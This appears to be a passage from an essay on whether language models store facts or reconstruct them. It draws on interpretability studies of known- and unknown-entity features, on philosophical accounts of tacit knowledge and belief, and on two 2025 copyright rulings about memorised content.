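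*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models don't do their best reasoning by default when they need to recall a fact. Reinforcement learning that rewards right answers can improve this reasoning. The paper adds that the reasoning need not be logical or even readable, as long as it helps the model recall the fact.

These results partly support the flow account, because what a model recalls depends in part on what it has just written. But they don't show that the model creates the fact at that point, since filler, a list of related facts and an added direction can all bring out an answer that none of them contains.

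### Known names and invented answers

*Memory Isn't Real* treats accurate recall and invention as the same process. If that were true of a language model, nothing inside the network would distinguish a question it can answer from one it can't.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 that distinguish known from unknown names. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got none right. They then used sparse autoencoders to look for features at the last token of each name. Some features were active almost only for known names, others almost only for unknown ones, and the best worked across all four categories. In the smaller Gemma model, "Michael Jordan" activated the known-name feature, while the misspelling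 "Michael Joordan" activated the unknown-name feature.

These features affect whether the model answers a question. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature in the chat version of the small Gemma model, it declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and also declined one about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature made refusals slightly less common, and in one case the model invented a fact about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist.

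The added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream, far from anything in a normal run. Ferrando and colleagues ran another test that doesn't have this problem. They changed the weights so that no layer could write the unknown-name feature, and the model refused much less often.

The heads that carry facts from the name to the final position attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even to a known name.

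Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described a related mechanism in Claude in 2025. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, Claude has a default circuit for declining to answer, and features for things it knows inhibit that circuit. If Claude recognises a name but lacks the particular fact, these features can still inhibit the circuit, and Claude gives a confident wrong answer.

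Recall and invention are only partly the same process. The last steps are probably much the same, because in both cases the model has to turn the attention heads' output into a fluent answer. Earlier in the network, known and unknown names produce different activity, which influences whether the model answers. That activity depends on the name rather than the particular fact, which is why it can misfire. It also doesn't show that facts are stored as separate items, since a network of diffuse tendencies could register a name's familiarity equally well.

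### What it means to know something without using it

People know their own phone number while they are asleep. A common explanation is that such knowledge is a disposition: they would give the number if someone asked, just as salt in a dry jar would dissolve in water. On this view, a model knows that Michael Jordan played basketball if it would say so under suitable prompts. Both accounts are compatible with this view, and *Memory Isn't Real* describes the weights as holding dispositions. The storage account also includes a claim about how the weights are arranged to produce the disposition, similar to explaining why salt dissolves by how its particles are arranged.

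A disposition can exist without showing itself. A glass packed in foam is fragile, although it wouldn't break if someone dropped it. The fictional capitals fit this pattern well, because the wording of the request blocked the answer and a change that carried no information about capitals removed the block.

It is harder to say whether a model knows the answers to questions it got wrong 1,000 times. Its activations favour the true answer over the false ones, but it is very unlikely to give that answer when asked. The experiment can't settle whether recognising the true answer counts as knowing it, so anyone who reports what a model knows should state which test it passed.

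Philosophers distinguish an active belief, which someone has in mind, from a standing belief, which they keep while thinking about something else. Beckmann matches active beliefs with features in the activations and standing beliefs with associations in the weights. While a model processes a recipe, the feature "plays basketball" may be absent from the residual stream, but the weights that would write it haven't changed.

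This mapping fits the difference in persistence between activations and weights, and it describes the fictional capitals well. It works less well as a test of belief. Some heads promote "basketball" even when the prompt asks for Jordan's country, so a feature can be active without being the model's answer. In the weights, the same matrix multiplication can be described as recalling stored features or as combining inputs. We can therefore use the mapping to decide where to look for a standing belief about Jordan, but not to show that the weights hold one as a separate item. Beckmann leaves the details for later work.

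Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, proposes a stricter standard based on the philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 account of tacit knowledge. Tacit knowledge is more than behaviour that happens to fit a rule, but less than a rule written in a database. It has three requirements:

- The system's inputs and outputs have meanings.
- Inputs about the same thing share a property that makes the system process them in the same way.
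- A common internal cause produces the answers to all of them.

Suppose a network correctly completes many sentences about where the Eiffel Tower is. If one mechanism produces all the answers, the network has tacit knowledge of the location. If it has memorised each sentence separately, it doesn't, even though it gives the same answers. An intervention can distinguish the two cases, because changing the shared mechanism changes every answer, while changing one memorised sentence changes only that answer.

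Davies thought that distributed networks would fail the requirement of a shared property, because the activity for a word varies with its context. Budding replies that similar vectors are enough. As evidence of a common cause, she relies on the ROME experiments, in which one edit changed the answers to many differently worded prompts.

But ROME's inserted signal can override the original fact, so its success doesn't show that the original had a single cause. The fictional capitals provide better evidence, because the model used an association it had already learned to answer a second request, without any change to its weights. However, the edited model that treated "toothache" and "tooth pain" differently behaved more like one that had memorised the phrases separately.

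Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that sophisticated mechanisms coexist with shallow ones in the same network. For example, a model might link a general feature for Michael Jordan to one for basketball, and also have learned particular phrases in which the words occur together. It would then have tacit knowledge of some facts but not others, or have it only under some wordings.

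William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon raised a more basic objection in 1990. People ordinarily think of beliefs as separate, so that a person can lose one and keep the rest, or act on one while another plays no part. They argued that a distributed network has no separate beliefs of this kind, because the same weights encode all its facts, and that it therefore makes no sense to ask which fact was responsible for an answer. They concluded that if human memory works the same way, people don't have beliefs as ordinarily understood.

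Pieces of knowledge can share weights and still be separable, as the rose and the steak were even though they shared all their connections. Activation patching also gives a clear meaning to the question of which information produced an answer. In Pythia, knowledge of Jordan's sport and knowledge of other facts about him depended mostly on different neurons, so they are at least partly independent.

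But the objection still has some force for language models. Editing one fact about a person often disturbs others, and the methods for deleting facts mostly block access to them rather than remove them. Until someone removes a naturally learned fact from a large model and shows that the rest is intact, the evidence supports only partial independence between facts. The work on hidden knowledge shows that a fact is present, but not that it is separate from others.

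### Two courts on what weights contain

The question matters in copyright law because a company that distributes a model may also be distributing whatever the model contains. Two courts reached different results in November 2025. In GEMA v OpenAI, brought by a German music rights society, a Munich court treated a language model's memorised song lyrics as copies. In Getty Images v Stability AI, the English High Court held that an image model's weights were not an infringing copy of its training images.

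The rulings contradict each other less than they seem to. The courts applied different national laws to different kinds of system, a text generator and an image generator. Both were also first-instance decisions, which higher courts can overturn.

When a model recites a long text word for word, its weights must contain that text in some form, which nobody disputes. That is enough if the legal test is whether someone can recover the work from the model. A test of whether some identifiable part of the model is a copy would also depend on how the text is stored, which recitation doesn't show.

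If a model doesn't produce a song's lyrics when asked, they may still be in its weights, because another request might bring them out. A songwriter who shows that a model can tell the real lyrics from altered ones has much weaker evidence that it stores them than one who gets it to recite them. Picking the right answer from 1,000 equally likely candidates takes about 10 bits of information, whereas reciting the 50-token passage in the earlier example takes about 200 bits more than ordinary prediction supplies.
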